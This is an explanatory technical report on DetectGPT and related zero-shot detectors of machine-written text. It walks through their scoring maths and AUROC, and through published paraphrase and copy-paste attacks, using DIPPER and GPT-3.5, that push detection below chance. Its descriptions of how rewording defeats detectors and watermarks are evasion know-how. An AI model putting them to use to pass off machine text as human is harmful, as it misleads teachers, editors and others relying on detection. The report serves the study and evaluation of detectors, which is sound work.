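# Why DetectGPT can score long paraphrased machine text as more human than human writing

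## Zero-shot detection and how its accuracy is measured

DetectGPT is a 2023 method for judging whether a language model wrote a passage of text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) reports a test of DetectGPT on machine text that a second model had paraphrased. The method did worse on longer passages than on shorter ones, even though longer passages contain more evidence and should be easier to judge. On the longer passages it did worse than chance, because it tended to score the paraphrased text as more human than text written by people.

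Detection is expected to improve with length because each word carries a little evidence about who wrote it. Over many words, the random variation averages out while a consistent difference, however small, adds up. Kirchenbauer and colleagues work this out for watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that a model's owner builds into its output. If each word is only slightly more likely than chance to carry the mark, the number of words needed for a confident detection grows as one over the square of that excess. That number can be large, but some length is always enough. DetectGPT uses only the probabilities that a language model gives to the text, not a watermark.

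### From probabilities to a score

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To score a finished passage, one feeds in its tokens in order and notes, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage. The product becomes tiny within a sentence, so in practice people add logarithms instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood:

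$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a three-token passage gets probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.30, which sum to a log-likelihood of −4.38. Further tokens lower the sum, so a long passage will normally have a lower log-likelihood than a short one, whoever wrote it. Dividing by $T$ removes most of that effect and gives an average of −1.46 per token. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, is $e$ raised to minus this average, or about 4.3 here. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 4.3 tokens at each step.

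Text from a language model tends to be predictable to that same model, because the model built it from tokens it rated as likely. A simple detector can therefore compute the average log-likelihood per token and label a passage machine-written if the average exceeds a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the most common zero-shot method and uses it as a baseline for its own method, which measures how far the log-likelihood falls when another model replaces a few of the words.

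"Zero-shot" means that the detector computes its score from a language model's probabilities and has had no training on texts labelled human or machine. The alternative is a trained classifier. Mitchell and colleagues object that such classifiers tend to overfit to the topics in their training data, and that each new language model calls for a new one. (Zero-shot detection still needs some human text in practice. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the usual way is to look at how human passages score.)

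A zero-shot score can involve two models, a source model that wrote the machine text and a scoring model that supplies the probabilities. In most of the DetectGPT experiments, one model did both. When Mitchell and colleagues scored text with a model other than its source, detection got worse by an amount that depended on the scorer. GPT-2, though older and smaller, was a better scorer than GPT-J. The distinction between source and scorer is harder to apply once somebody rewords the text, because the source model didn't choose many of the new words.

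### Paraphrasers

A paraphraser is a model that rewords a passage while keeping its meaning. In a paraphrase attack, someone runs machine text through a paraphraser to get it past a detector, and the output is called attacked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used two quite different paraphrasers.

One was DIPPER, which Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They took T5-XXL, a text-to-text model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and trained it further on 6.3 million pairs of passages. The pairs came from different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translations of a paragraph are in effect paraphrases of each other. DIPPER has two controls, each running from 0 to 100. One sets how much of the wording changes, with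 20 meaning very roughly a fifth, and the other sets how much the content is reordered. DIPPER can also use the text around the passage, which earlier paraphrasers mostly could not because they worked a sentence at a time.

DIPPER keeps the meaning well, though not perfectly. By an automatic measure of similarity, 88% to 99% of its paraphrases were closer to the original than the typical human paraphrase is. The human annotators were also mostly satisfied, but in one sample with the word-change control at 60, DIPPER dropped a video-game character's actual moves and made up others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set both controls to 40, which they regarded as moderate.

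Their other paraphraser was GPT-3.5, the general-purpose OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT at the time. After trying several prompts, they chose one that addresses the model as an expert copy-editor and tells it to paraphrase every sentence, keep all the information and keep roughly the same length. The prompt also tells it to include relevant information about any public figures or organisations in the text, so the output may contain material that the original lacked. But despite the length instruction, GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long passages, sometimes cutting them by more than half. DIPPER also shortened its input, but by less.

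In all these experiments, paraphrased machine text still counts as machine text. Krishna and colleagues raise an objection to this: a detector for one model's output is arguably right not to flag text that a different model has rewritten. They answer that such a detector is of little use if rewording the text defeats it. Their way of labeling the text is sensible for someone who wants to know whether a person wrote an essay, and the rest of the literature follows it.

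### AUROC

Mitchell and colleagues compared human articles with machine passages made by giving the model the first 30 tokens of each article and letting it continue, so each machine passage has a human counterpart on the same subject. The detector gives every passage a score, with higher meaning more machine-like, and labels those above a threshold as machine-written. Lowering the threshold catches more of the machine texts, which raises the true positive rate (TPR), but also flags more of the human ones, which raises the false positive rate (FPR). AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR over all possible thresholds.

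*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains the area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To estimate it from a sample, one compares every positive with every negative, counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if it scores lower, and takes the average.

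AUROC can be calculated by hand for six passages. Suppose three human texts score 1, 2 and 3, and three machine texts score 2.5, 3.5 and 4. The machine text at 2.5 scores above two of the human texts, and the other two machine texts score above all three. That puts 8 of the 9 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.89. Now suppose an attack lowers the machine scores to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 without changing the human scores. The machine text at 0.5 scores above no human text, the one at 1.5 above one, and the one at 2.5 above two. Only 3 of the 9 pairs are now in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.33.

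The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 100 to all of them does not change it. For the same reason, an AUROC does not indicate which class's scores moved. The result could have been the same 0.33 if the machine scores had stayed the same and the human scores had risen far enough.

### Overlap, reversal and missed texts

An AUROC near 0.5 usually means that the two classes' scores overlap so much that they carry little or no information about who wrote a text. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the scores carry information but rank the two classes in the wrong order, with attacked text tending to score below human text. The rest of this report calls this a "reversal", though some papers call such results inverted.

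How far under 0.5 does the figure have to be? Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of the area. It needs the chance that two random machine texts both outscore one human text, and the chance that one machine text outscores two human texts. If the classes really score alike, each of these is one third, and the standard error works out at about 0.018 with 500 passages in each class and 0.033 with 150 in each. An AUROC of 0.47 from 150 passages a side is therefore no evidence of a reversal, while 0.40 would be hard to put down to luck. (With three passages a side the standard error is about 0.25, so the 0.33 in the worked example would prove nothing if it were data.)

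In medical statistics, an AUROC below 0.5 is usually a mistake. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of the four and traces it to a wrong software setting, typically one that treats high values as a sign of disease when low values are. Correcting the setting brings the AUROC above 0.5. When a detector's AUROC is well above 0.5 on untouched machine text but below 0.5 on attacked text, with the same setting throughout, the attack has changed the relation between score and author, and the setting is not the cause.

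The same damage to a text can affect two detection scores differently. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tests several simple detectors when random replacements affect between 5% and 50% of a text. The AUROC of a detector that uses the average rank of each token in the scoring model's list of candidates fell from 0.949 on clean text to 0.068, close to a complete reversal. The AUROC of another, which uses the logarithm of the rank, fell from 0.893 to 0.467. These are averages over nine combinations of dataset and source model and six replacement rates, so the 0.467 could combine cases above and below 0.5.

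A detector can also have a high AUROC but catch few machine texts at a low false positive rate. Someone who accuses students of cheating cannot use a threshold that flags a tenth of the honest ones, so Krishna and colleagues fix the false positive rate (FPR) at 1% and report the share of machine texts that the detector still catches, or true positive rate (TPR). They add that even 1% is probably too high in practice. TPR at 1% FPR depends only on the machine texts that score above nearly all human texts. For example, if 100 human passages score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and every machine passage scores 95.5, then each machine passage outranks 95 of the human ones and the AUROC is 0.95. But the threshold that flags exactly one human passage lies between 99 and 100, so the detector catches no machine passages.

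Real detectors show a milder version of this. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine detectors on machine text before and after a DIPPER paraphrase. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the unaltered human documents and used the other half for the measurement. Four of the nine were Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models; Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT; Lastde, which treats the token likelihoods as a time series; and plain average log-likelihood.

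| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | TPR at 1% FPR before | TPR at 1% FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (scoring with GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

All nine detectors caught fewer machine texts after the paraphrase, but none reversed, and the AUROC rose for five of them. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the machine scores more uniform. That would explain both changes, since fewer machine texts then score very low, which raises the AUROC, and fewer score high enough to pass the strict threshold. Average log-likelihood is the clearest example of a detector missing texts without reversing. It caught only 6% of the paraphrased texts but still ranked about 69% of pairs correctly.

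A collapse in TPR at a low FPR is weak evidence of a reversal, because it describes only the top of the score range. Krishna and colleagues found that DIPPER at its strongest setting cut DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% FPR from 70.3% to 4.6% on text from GPT-2 XL, and from 14.3% to 0.3% on text from a larger model, OPT-13B. Random scores would catch 1%. The 0.3% means that paraphrased texts passed the threshold less often than human texts did, which is what one would expect under a reversal. AUROC can also show a reversal when TPR is well above chance. If 40% of paraphrased texts scored above every human text and the other 60% scored below every human text, the AUROC would be 0.40, but the detector could still catch 40% of the machine texts without flagging any human text.

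## How DetectGPT scores a passage

DetectGPT compares a passage with copies of itself in which another model has replaced some of the words. The comparison is meant to cancel out the effects of subject and style. A plain human news report can be more predictable than a machine-written story about dragons, and a detector that uses only average log-likelihood would score the human report as more machine-like. A copy that keeps 85% of the words also keeps nearly all of the subject and style, so the difference between a passage and its copies depends mostly on whether the scoring model assigns higher probability to the passage's own words than to other words that would fit.

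### The procedure

The first step is to blank out some words. Mitchell and colleagues pick pairs of neighbouring words at random until about 15% of the passage is gone, which comes to 15 pairs in a passage of 200 words. Their code keeps at least one visible word between any two blanks. (The setting in the code is 0.3, not 0.15, because it also counts the word on either side of each pair.)

A mask-filling model then fills the blanks. Most of the experiments used T5-3B, a Google model with 3 billion parameters trained to restore missing stretches of text. It uses the text on both sides of a blank to write a replacement, which need not be two words long. Each copy has its own set of blanks and randomly sampled fills, so every copy is different. Mitchell and colleagues made up to 100 copies of each passage in their main experiments, and up to 1,000 in a separate test of how the number of copies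 affects the results.

Next, the scoring model computes the log-likelihood of the passage and of every copy. It has to read each copy in full, because a changed word also changes the probabilities of the words after it. Write $x$ for the passage, $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$ for the copies and $p$ for the scoring model's probability. The perturbation discrepancy is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

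The normalised discrepancy is $z = d / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the copies' log-likelihoods:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\log p(\tilde{x}_i) - m\right)^2}$$

and $m$ is their average. Dividing by $s$ puts passages on a common scale, since the same drop means less if the copies differ widely among themselves. DetectGPT labels a passage machine-written if $z$ exceeds a threshold.

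The table below works through two passages of 200 tokens each, with invented log-likelihoods and only five copies.

| | Passage | Five copies | Average of copies | $d$ | $s$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text | −480 | −492, −488, −497, −485, −498 | −492 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Human text | −450 | −456, −443, −451, −459, −446 | −451 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.15 |

The human passage has the higher log-likelihood, so a plain likelihood detector would rate it as more machine-like. DetectGPT ranks the two passages correctly. All five copies of the machine passage have a lower log-likelihood than the original, while two copies of the human passage have a higher one. Any DetectGPT threshold between 0.15 and 2.1 separates the passages.

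Mitchell and colleagues' released code differs from the DetectGPT paper in two ways. The paper's pseudocode divides $d$ by the square root of the standard deviation, but the code divides by the standard deviation itself, as above. The code also uses the average log-likelihood per token instead of the sum in the formula. In the example, this would make $d$ 0.06 for the machine passage and 0.005 for the human one. Averaging hardly affects $z$, because it shrinks $d$ and $s$ by the same factor as long as the copies have about as many tokens as the original.

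### The hypothesis and the first results

DetectGPT relies on the hypothesis that, if the copies are still plausible text, $d$ is large and positive with high probability for passages sampled from the source model and tends toward zero for human text.

Eric Mitchell, the method's lead developer, explained the intuition in Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023). Even a powerful language model has arbitrary biases toward certain phrasings of an idea. Its own output follows those biases, so almost any rewording lowers the probability the model assigns to the text. A human writer doesn't share the biases, so rewording a human passage should raise the probability about as often as it lowers it.

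The first tests supported this. Mitchell and colleagues used 500 news articles from the XSum dataset and five source models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). When each source model scored its own text, DetectGPT's AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99. For GPT-NeoX, the hardest case, DetectGPT reached 0.95, while the best earlier zero-shot method reached 0.81. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) repeated the XSum test with the same five models and reported 0.94 to 0.99 for DetectGPT, so the result holds up outside the original group.

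Those figures come from a controlled comparison in which the code trims each machine passage and its human counterpart to the same number of words, so length can't distinguish them. The code also leaves the 30-token human prompt at the start of each machine passage. The local models' passages were 150 to 200 tokens long, so 15% to 20% of the "machine" text was human and identical to the opening of the human passage it was compared with. This probably made detection slightly harder.

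### Curvature

The full title of the DetectGPT paper describes the method as using "probability curvature". The phrase refers to the shape of an imagined landscape in which each point is a passage and its height is the passage's log-likelihood. Machine text is supposed to sit near the top of a hill, where every small edit leads down, and human text on ordinary ground, where some edits lead up and others down.

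For a smooth function $f$ of several variables, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, $H$. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature over all directions and is negative at the top of a hill. Hutchinson's trace estimator is a way to find the trace by random sampling. If $v$ is a random vector whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

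$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H v\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the curvature along $v$, and a finite difference approximates it. One takes a step forward and a step back, then compares the two heights with the starting height:

$$v^\top H v \approx f(x+v) + f(x-v) - 2f(x)$$

If the noise is symmetric, meaning that $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, the forward and backward steps have the same average height. Substituting and rearranging gives

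$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+v)\right] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

The left side has the same form as $d$ if $f$ is the log-likelihood and a reworded copy of the passage replaces $x+v$. A large positive $d$ would then mean a strongly negative trace, with the passage on a hilltop of the log-likelihood.

We can check the formula in one dimension. The function $f(x) = -1.5x^2$ has a second derivative of −3 everywhere. At $x=0$, where $f$ is 0, steps of +1 and −1 both lower it to −1.5, so the left side is 1.5, which is half of 3, as it should be. On the line $f(x) = 2x$, steps of +1 and −1 change $f$ by +2 and −2, so the left side is zero, which is correct because a straight line has no curvature.

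For text this is only an analogy, because a passage is a string of discrete tokens and so has no $x+v$ and no Hessian. Mitchell and colleagues suggest thinking of T5 as taking a small step in a continuous space of meanings and then turning the result back into words. On this reading, the method measures curvature only among plausible texts. The restriction matters because random replacements would lower the log-likelihood of almost any passage, whoever wrote it.

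The analogy is weakest on symmetry. T5 does not pair each rewording with an opposite one, and nothing ensures that its rewordings balance out. Suppose that on the slope $f(x) = 2x$ three steps out of four go uphill. The average height after a step is then 1, and the left side of the formula is −1, even though the slope is straight. Similarly, $d$ will be negative for a passage if T5 tends to replace its words with likelier ones, whether or not the passage is in a valley.

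Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that copies too far from the original may lie in a different part of the landscape and give a poor estimate. They describe $d$ as an approximate measure of local optimality, and say they call it curvature only because earlier work did. "Local optimality" is the safer description because it claims only that the passage scores higher than its neighbours.

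### What determines the sign of the score

A short calculation, which does not come from the DetectGPT paper, makes the two parts of the hypothesis easier to examine. Take one passage and one set of blanks. Let $w$ be the author's words in the blanks, $\tilde{w}$ T5's words, and $c$ everything outside the blanks, both before and after. The probability of the passage is the probability of $c$ times the probability of $w$ given $c$. The first factor is the same for the copy, so it cancels:

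$$\log p(x) - \log p(\tilde{x}) = \log p(w \mid c) - \log p(\tilde{w} \mid c)$$

The score $d$ compares the passage's original words with T5's replacements. On average, it is positive if the scoring model assigns the original words a higher probability, and negative if it assigns them a lower one.

For human text, $d$ averages zero only if the scoring model assigns human words and T5's words the same likelihood on average. This would be exactly true if people chose words with the same probabilities as T5. Otherwise, a zero average would be a coincidence, and changing the scoring model or the mask-filling model could shift the average away from zero.

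For the source model's own samples, the author's words follow the scoring model's distribution $p$, and T5's follow some other distribution $q$. The average of $d$ then works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q) - H(p)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $q$ differs from $p$ and is never negative. $H$ is entropy, which is higher when word choice is more varied. So $d$ is positive on average whenever T5's word choices are at least as varied as the source model's.

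$d$ can be negative if T5's choices are much less varied than the source model's. Suppose two words could fill a blank, and the source model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its own samples then have an average log-probability of −0.67. If T5 picks the more likely word 90% of the time, its fills average −0.55, so $d$ averages −0.12 even though the source model wrote the passage and is scoring it. Mitchell and colleagues sampled from T5's full distribution in their main experiments, which keeps its fills varied. For the tests on GPT-3, they cut off the least likely 5%.

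### When the scoring model is not the source model

In practice, the most important condition is that the scorer is the source model, because a teacher or editor rarely knows which model wrote a text. Bao and colleagues measured how much detection worsens with a different scorer by scoring text from five source models twice, once with the source model and once with GPT-Neo-2.7B. The figures are AUROCs averaged over news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories.

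| Source model | DetectGPT, source model scores | DetectGPT, GPT-Neo-2.7B scores | Average log-likelihood, source model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.913 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.976 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.890 |
| GPT-J | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.795 |
| Average | 0.955 | 0.874 | 0.868 |

DetectGPT with one fixed scoring model does about as well as plain log-likelihood computed with the model that generated the text, so a mismatched scorer cancels most of the gain from DetectGPT's extra computation. The loss was largest on Wikipedia paragraphs, where the AUROC for GPT-2 text fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

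Bao and colleagues again used GPT-Neo-2.7B to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available. DetectGPT reached 0.82 on ChatGPT text and 0.62 on GPT-4 text. Average log-likelihood from the same scorer reached 0.94 and 0.82, so DetectGPT did worse than the baseline it was designed to beat. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, but the difficulty is the same for any current model whose owner does not release its probabilities.

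A mismatched scorer can also reverse the ranking. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024) used $d$ to score text from 16 models with 23 scoring models, averaging results over Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had AUROCs between 0.14 and 0.25 on text from the four smallest source models. Its AUROC was 0.14 on text from one of these, DistilGPT2, which had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own text. None of the text had been paraphrased, so a reversal can happen with ordinary machine text if the scorer is much larger than the source.

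Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this by how well each scorer fits human writing. A large model assigns a high likelihood and a high $d$ to human text, but lower values to the output of weaker models. A small model assigns low values to human text and higher values to the output of any model its own size or larger. Small models are therefore better scorers overall. On GPT-4 text, OPT-125M reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for OPT-6.7B.

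### Edited text and implausible fills

The hypothesis concerns unedited samples. To simulate a person revising machine text, Mitchell and colleagues used T5-3B to replace five-word spans of the machine passages before running the detector. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the words replaced. Mitchell was more cautious when he spoke to Stanford HAI, saying the detector still worked fairly well if under 10% to 15% of the words were changed.

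This was an easy test for DetectGPT because T5 both edited the text and filled the masks. When a mask covers words that T5 has already replaced, T5 has written both versions, so by the calculation above the expected difference is about zero. Replacing a quarter of the words should therefore reduce $d$ by about a quarter. Each replaced word would reduce $d$ more if the editor's words were less likely than T5's under the scoring model.

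The fills also have to be plausible. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) ran DetectGPT with two mask-filling models, T5-3B and the smaller T5-large, and averaged the results over six source models and three datasets. Going from 10 copies to 100 raised the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.921 with T5-3B, and from 0.779 to 0.845 with T5-large, so 100 copies from the smaller model gave a lower AUROC than 10 from the larger one. More copies reduce the random error in the average, but they don't make the fills more plausible. An awkward fill lowers the log-likelihood of human and machine text alike, which obscures the difference that DetectGPT relies on.

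### Does human text really score zero?

Human text probably does not average a score of zero as a rule. Su and colleagues assume instead that rewording makes both human and machine text less predictable to the model, with a larger effect on machine text. The average score for human text would then be above zero, but detection could still work well if machine text scored even higher.

The average for human text also depends on the scoring model. Mireshghallah and colleagues scored the same human passages with OPT-125M and OPT-6.7B, and the average $d$ was higher under the larger model, so it cannot be zero under both. The calculation above suggests that this is because a better language model assigns a higher probability to the human writer's word, which suits the context, relative to T5's substitute, which fits slightly less well.

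Text from the scoring model's training data also tends to have a high $d$. In the 2023 version of their study, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same comparison to find out whether a passage was in a model's training data. The second part of the hypothesis is therefore most likely to hold for human text the scoring model was not trained on.

This may explain a case where DetectGPT failed even with the right scorer and unedited text. On Wikipedia paragraphs, Su and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.47 for LLaMA-13B, with LLaMA-13B also doing the scoring. They had 300 passages in each class, so 0.47 is within the range of chance. Bao and colleagues got 0.52 for the same model and 0.55 for its successor, Llama 2. They note that LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, and DetectGPT reached 0.99 on the same kind of paragraph from GPT-2. But LLaMA-13B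 is also a much larger model than GPT-2, so these results cannot separate the effect of training on Wikipedia from the effect of being a better model. On stories, DetectGPT still reached 0.83 to 0.86 for LLaMA-13B.

The first part of the hypothesis is well supported for 2023 models when the model that scores the text also generated it. The second part is an approximation that depends on the scorer, the mask-filling model and the text. DetectGPT works when machine text has a higher $d$ than human text. Human text does not have to score zero for this to happen, and a score of zero does not guarantee it.

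### NPR and Fast-DetectGPT

Two detectors from later in 2023 keep the idea of comparing a passage with alternatives but change what they compare. NPR, short for normalised perturbed log-rank, comes from Su and colleagues. It uses the same kind of reworded copies but replaces log-likelihood with the logarithm of each token's rank, which is 0 for the scoring model's likeliest token. Writing $\log r(x)$ for the average log-rank over a passage, the score is

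$$\mathrm{NPR}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log r(\tilde{x}_i)}{\log r(x)}$$

If a passage has an average log-rank of 1.0 and its reworded copies average 1.3, its NPR is 1.3. Rewording normally raises the ranks, and does so more for machine text, so a higher score indicates machine text. With the same copies, NPR's average AUROC was higher than DetectGPT's by 0.009 on news, 0.020 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.023 on stories. On Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, NPR with about 10 copies performed as well as DetectGPT with 100.

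Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, replaces the copies with a calculation at each position in the passage. It compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average log-probability of tokens drawn at random from a language model's predictions for that position. Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average log-probability of a random draw is −0.80. If the passage contains the first token, whose log-probability is −0.36, that position counts 0.44 in favour of a machine. If it contains the third, at −2.30, the position counts 1.50 against.

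Formally, let $q$ be the model that supplies the alternatives and $p$ the scoring model. The two may be the same. The mean and variance at position $j$ are sums over every token $u$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mu_j = \sum_u q(u \mid x_{<j}) \log p(u \mid x_{<j})$$

$$\sigma_j^2 = \sum_u q(u \mid x_{<j}) \log^2 p(u \mid x_{<j}) - \mu_j^2$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is the passage up to position $j$. The score adds these up over the passage:

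$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \sum_j \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

When $p$ and $q$ are the same model, $-\sum_j \mu_j$ is the total entropy of its predictions. The numerator is then log-likelihood plus entropy, which people had long used as separate detectors. Adding entropy adjusts for how predictable each position was, so an unlikely word lowers the numerator less where the model's predictions were spread over many words.

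Fast-DetectGPT leaves the passage unchanged. Each alternative is a different token that follows the original preceding words, and it doesn't affect later tokens, so the model only has to process the passage once. In a speed test on XSum text from five source models, Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes and DetectGPT about 22 hours. Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.989 against 0.955 with the source model used for scoring. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) describes a later detector that builds on the same score.

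Bao and colleagues report that human text scores close to 0 on this scale and machine text around 3. Like DetectGPT's zero, these positions are not fixed. If the same model writes the text by sampling from its unaltered probabilities, supplies the alternatives and computes the scores, each token in the passage is a random draw from the distribution that defines $\mu_j$. Machine text must then average exactly 0, and human text has to fall below 0 for the detector to work. For machine text to average near 3, something in this setup must differ, such as a sampling method that favours likely tokens or a scoring model that is not the source.

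## The experiment in which the ordering reversed

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested DetectGPT under its most favorable condition, using the model that generated the text to score it, but its ranking still reversed after another model rewrote the text. They were studying watermarks and argued that detectors should be judged by how much text they need, so they plotted AUROC against the number of tokens, T, for a watermark and three alternatives. DetectGPT represented the detectors that rely on a model's probabilities. They released the study in June 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

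### The texts and the detector settings

The source model was LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave it the openings of news pages from C4, a large cleaned-up collection of web text, and had it continue each one for about 1,000 tokens. The human text was each page's original continuation. They kept passages within 25 tokens of the target length and used about 500 or more in each class. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce an AUROC below 0.46.

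LLaMA sampled its words at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature rescales a model's probabilities before it picks a token, and values below 1 shift probability towards the more likely tokens. At 0.7, two candidates with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.64 and 0.36. This should make the machine text slightly more predictable and, if anything, easier for DetectGPT to catch, though probably not by much. When Su and colleagues restricted four models, including LLaMA-13B, to their more likely tokens, DetectGPT's average AUROC changed by less than 0.02 on each of three kinds of text.

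Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran DetectGPT from the official code, with LLaMA-7B as the scoring model, T5-3B as the mask-filling model, 100 copies of each passage and the normalised discrepancy $z$. They regarded these as its strongest settings.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the detector on the continuations alone, without the openings that preceded them. The original DetectGPT code keeps the human prompt at the start of each machine passage, although they assumed that it also tested continuations alone. The first few words of a continuation are harder to predict without the opening, but this is true of the human continuations too, so the missing text doesn't obviously explain why machine text scored below human text.

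### What the paraphrasers did to the length

The experiment ran DIPPER with both of its controls set to 40. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of a different kind of watermark, used the same values after preliminary tests showed that these settings changed the text significantly but preserved its content. DIPPER returned about 800 tokens on average from inputs of about 1,000.

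GPT-3.5 shortened LLaMA's 1,000-token texts to about 300 tokens. It also returned about 300 tokens in a separate experiment with 600-token inputs, so the length of its output hardly depended on the length of its input. A 300-token version of a 1,000-token text could keep at most 30% of LLaMA's tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that the shortening makes this attack stronger in one sense, because it removes some of the original information.

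Fourteen graduate students also paraphrased watermarked text by hand, but DetectGPT was tested only on the machine attacks, so it is unknown whether human paraphrases would have reversed its ranking.

### How they measured accuracy at different lengths

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured a detector's accuracy at a given length, such as 100 tokens, by cutting every passage to that length and scoring the shortened text. A watermark detector can score every length in one pass because it keeps a running count of marked tokens. DetectGPT has to make and score 100 new copies of each shortened passage at every length. With 500 passages in each of the two classes, a single point on the graph requires 100,000 copies.

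Scoring one set of about 500 passages with DetectGPT, each around 1,000 tokens long, took well over 12 hours. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore measured DetectGPT at only a few values of T, and its curves have far fewer points than the watermark's.

Unlike the other points, the last point on each DetectGPT curve comes from scoring the full sequences, whatever their individual lengths. It is plotted at the average length of the attacked texts, which is about 800 tokens for DIPPER and 300 for GPT-3.5. This difference in procedure matters when interpreting the trend with length, because the reversal appears at that end of the curve.

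### The reversal

Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted DetectGPT's scores against T in two charts, one for human text and one for attacked text. At small T, human text scored lower than paraphrased machine text, as it should. With both paraphrasers, the order reversed at larger T. They use this reversal to explain the AUROC curves, which they describe as looking "inverted" at the last points, 300 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 800 for DIPPER.

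The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of values, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The curves also don't show the exact length at which the ranking reverses, because DetectGPT has too few points and the two paraphrasers' curves end at very different lengths. The ranking had already reversed for GPT-3.5's output by 300 tokens, while the paper describes the reversal for DIPPER at 800. It seems unlikely that both reverse at the same length, but the comparison is rough because the procedure differed at the last point.

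Outliers are unlikely to have produced the reversal, because it appears in both the score charts and the AUROC charts. The score charts have one curve per attack, presumably an average, which a few extreme passages can move without changing how most pairs rank. AUROC depends only on how the pairs rank.

DetectGPT normally improves with length. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), its AUROC fell as the texts got shorter, as did every other detector's. Kirchenbauer and colleagues contrast DetectGPT's score charts with those for the watermark. The watermark's score for human text stayed very low at every length, while its score for attacked text kept rising. They attribute the wide gap largely to the fact that the human score didn't grow. Nothing keeps DetectGPT's scores for human text constant as length increases.

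Two more charts plot the true positive rate for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, using texts that were 1,000 tokens long before the attack. DetectGPT did poorly against both paraphrasers in this range. The charts provide little evidence about a reversal because they omit false positive rates above 10%. Their left edge is also not very informative, since 0.1% of the 500 human passages is only half a passage.

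### Copy-paste mixtures

In the other attack, Kirchenbauer and colleagues placed fragments of the text to be detected inside a longer passage. They used one or three fragments, which together made up 25% or 10% of the passage. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, three fragments making up 10% would be about 33 tokens each.

The surrounding text was not the same for every detector:

| Detector | Inserted fragments | Surrounding text |
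|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Watermarked LLaMA text | Human text |
| Retrieval | Unwatermarked LLaMA text | Watermarked LLaMA text |
| DetectGPT | Unwatermarked LLaMA text | Watermarked LLaMA text |
| RADAR | Unwatermarked LLaMA text | Human text |

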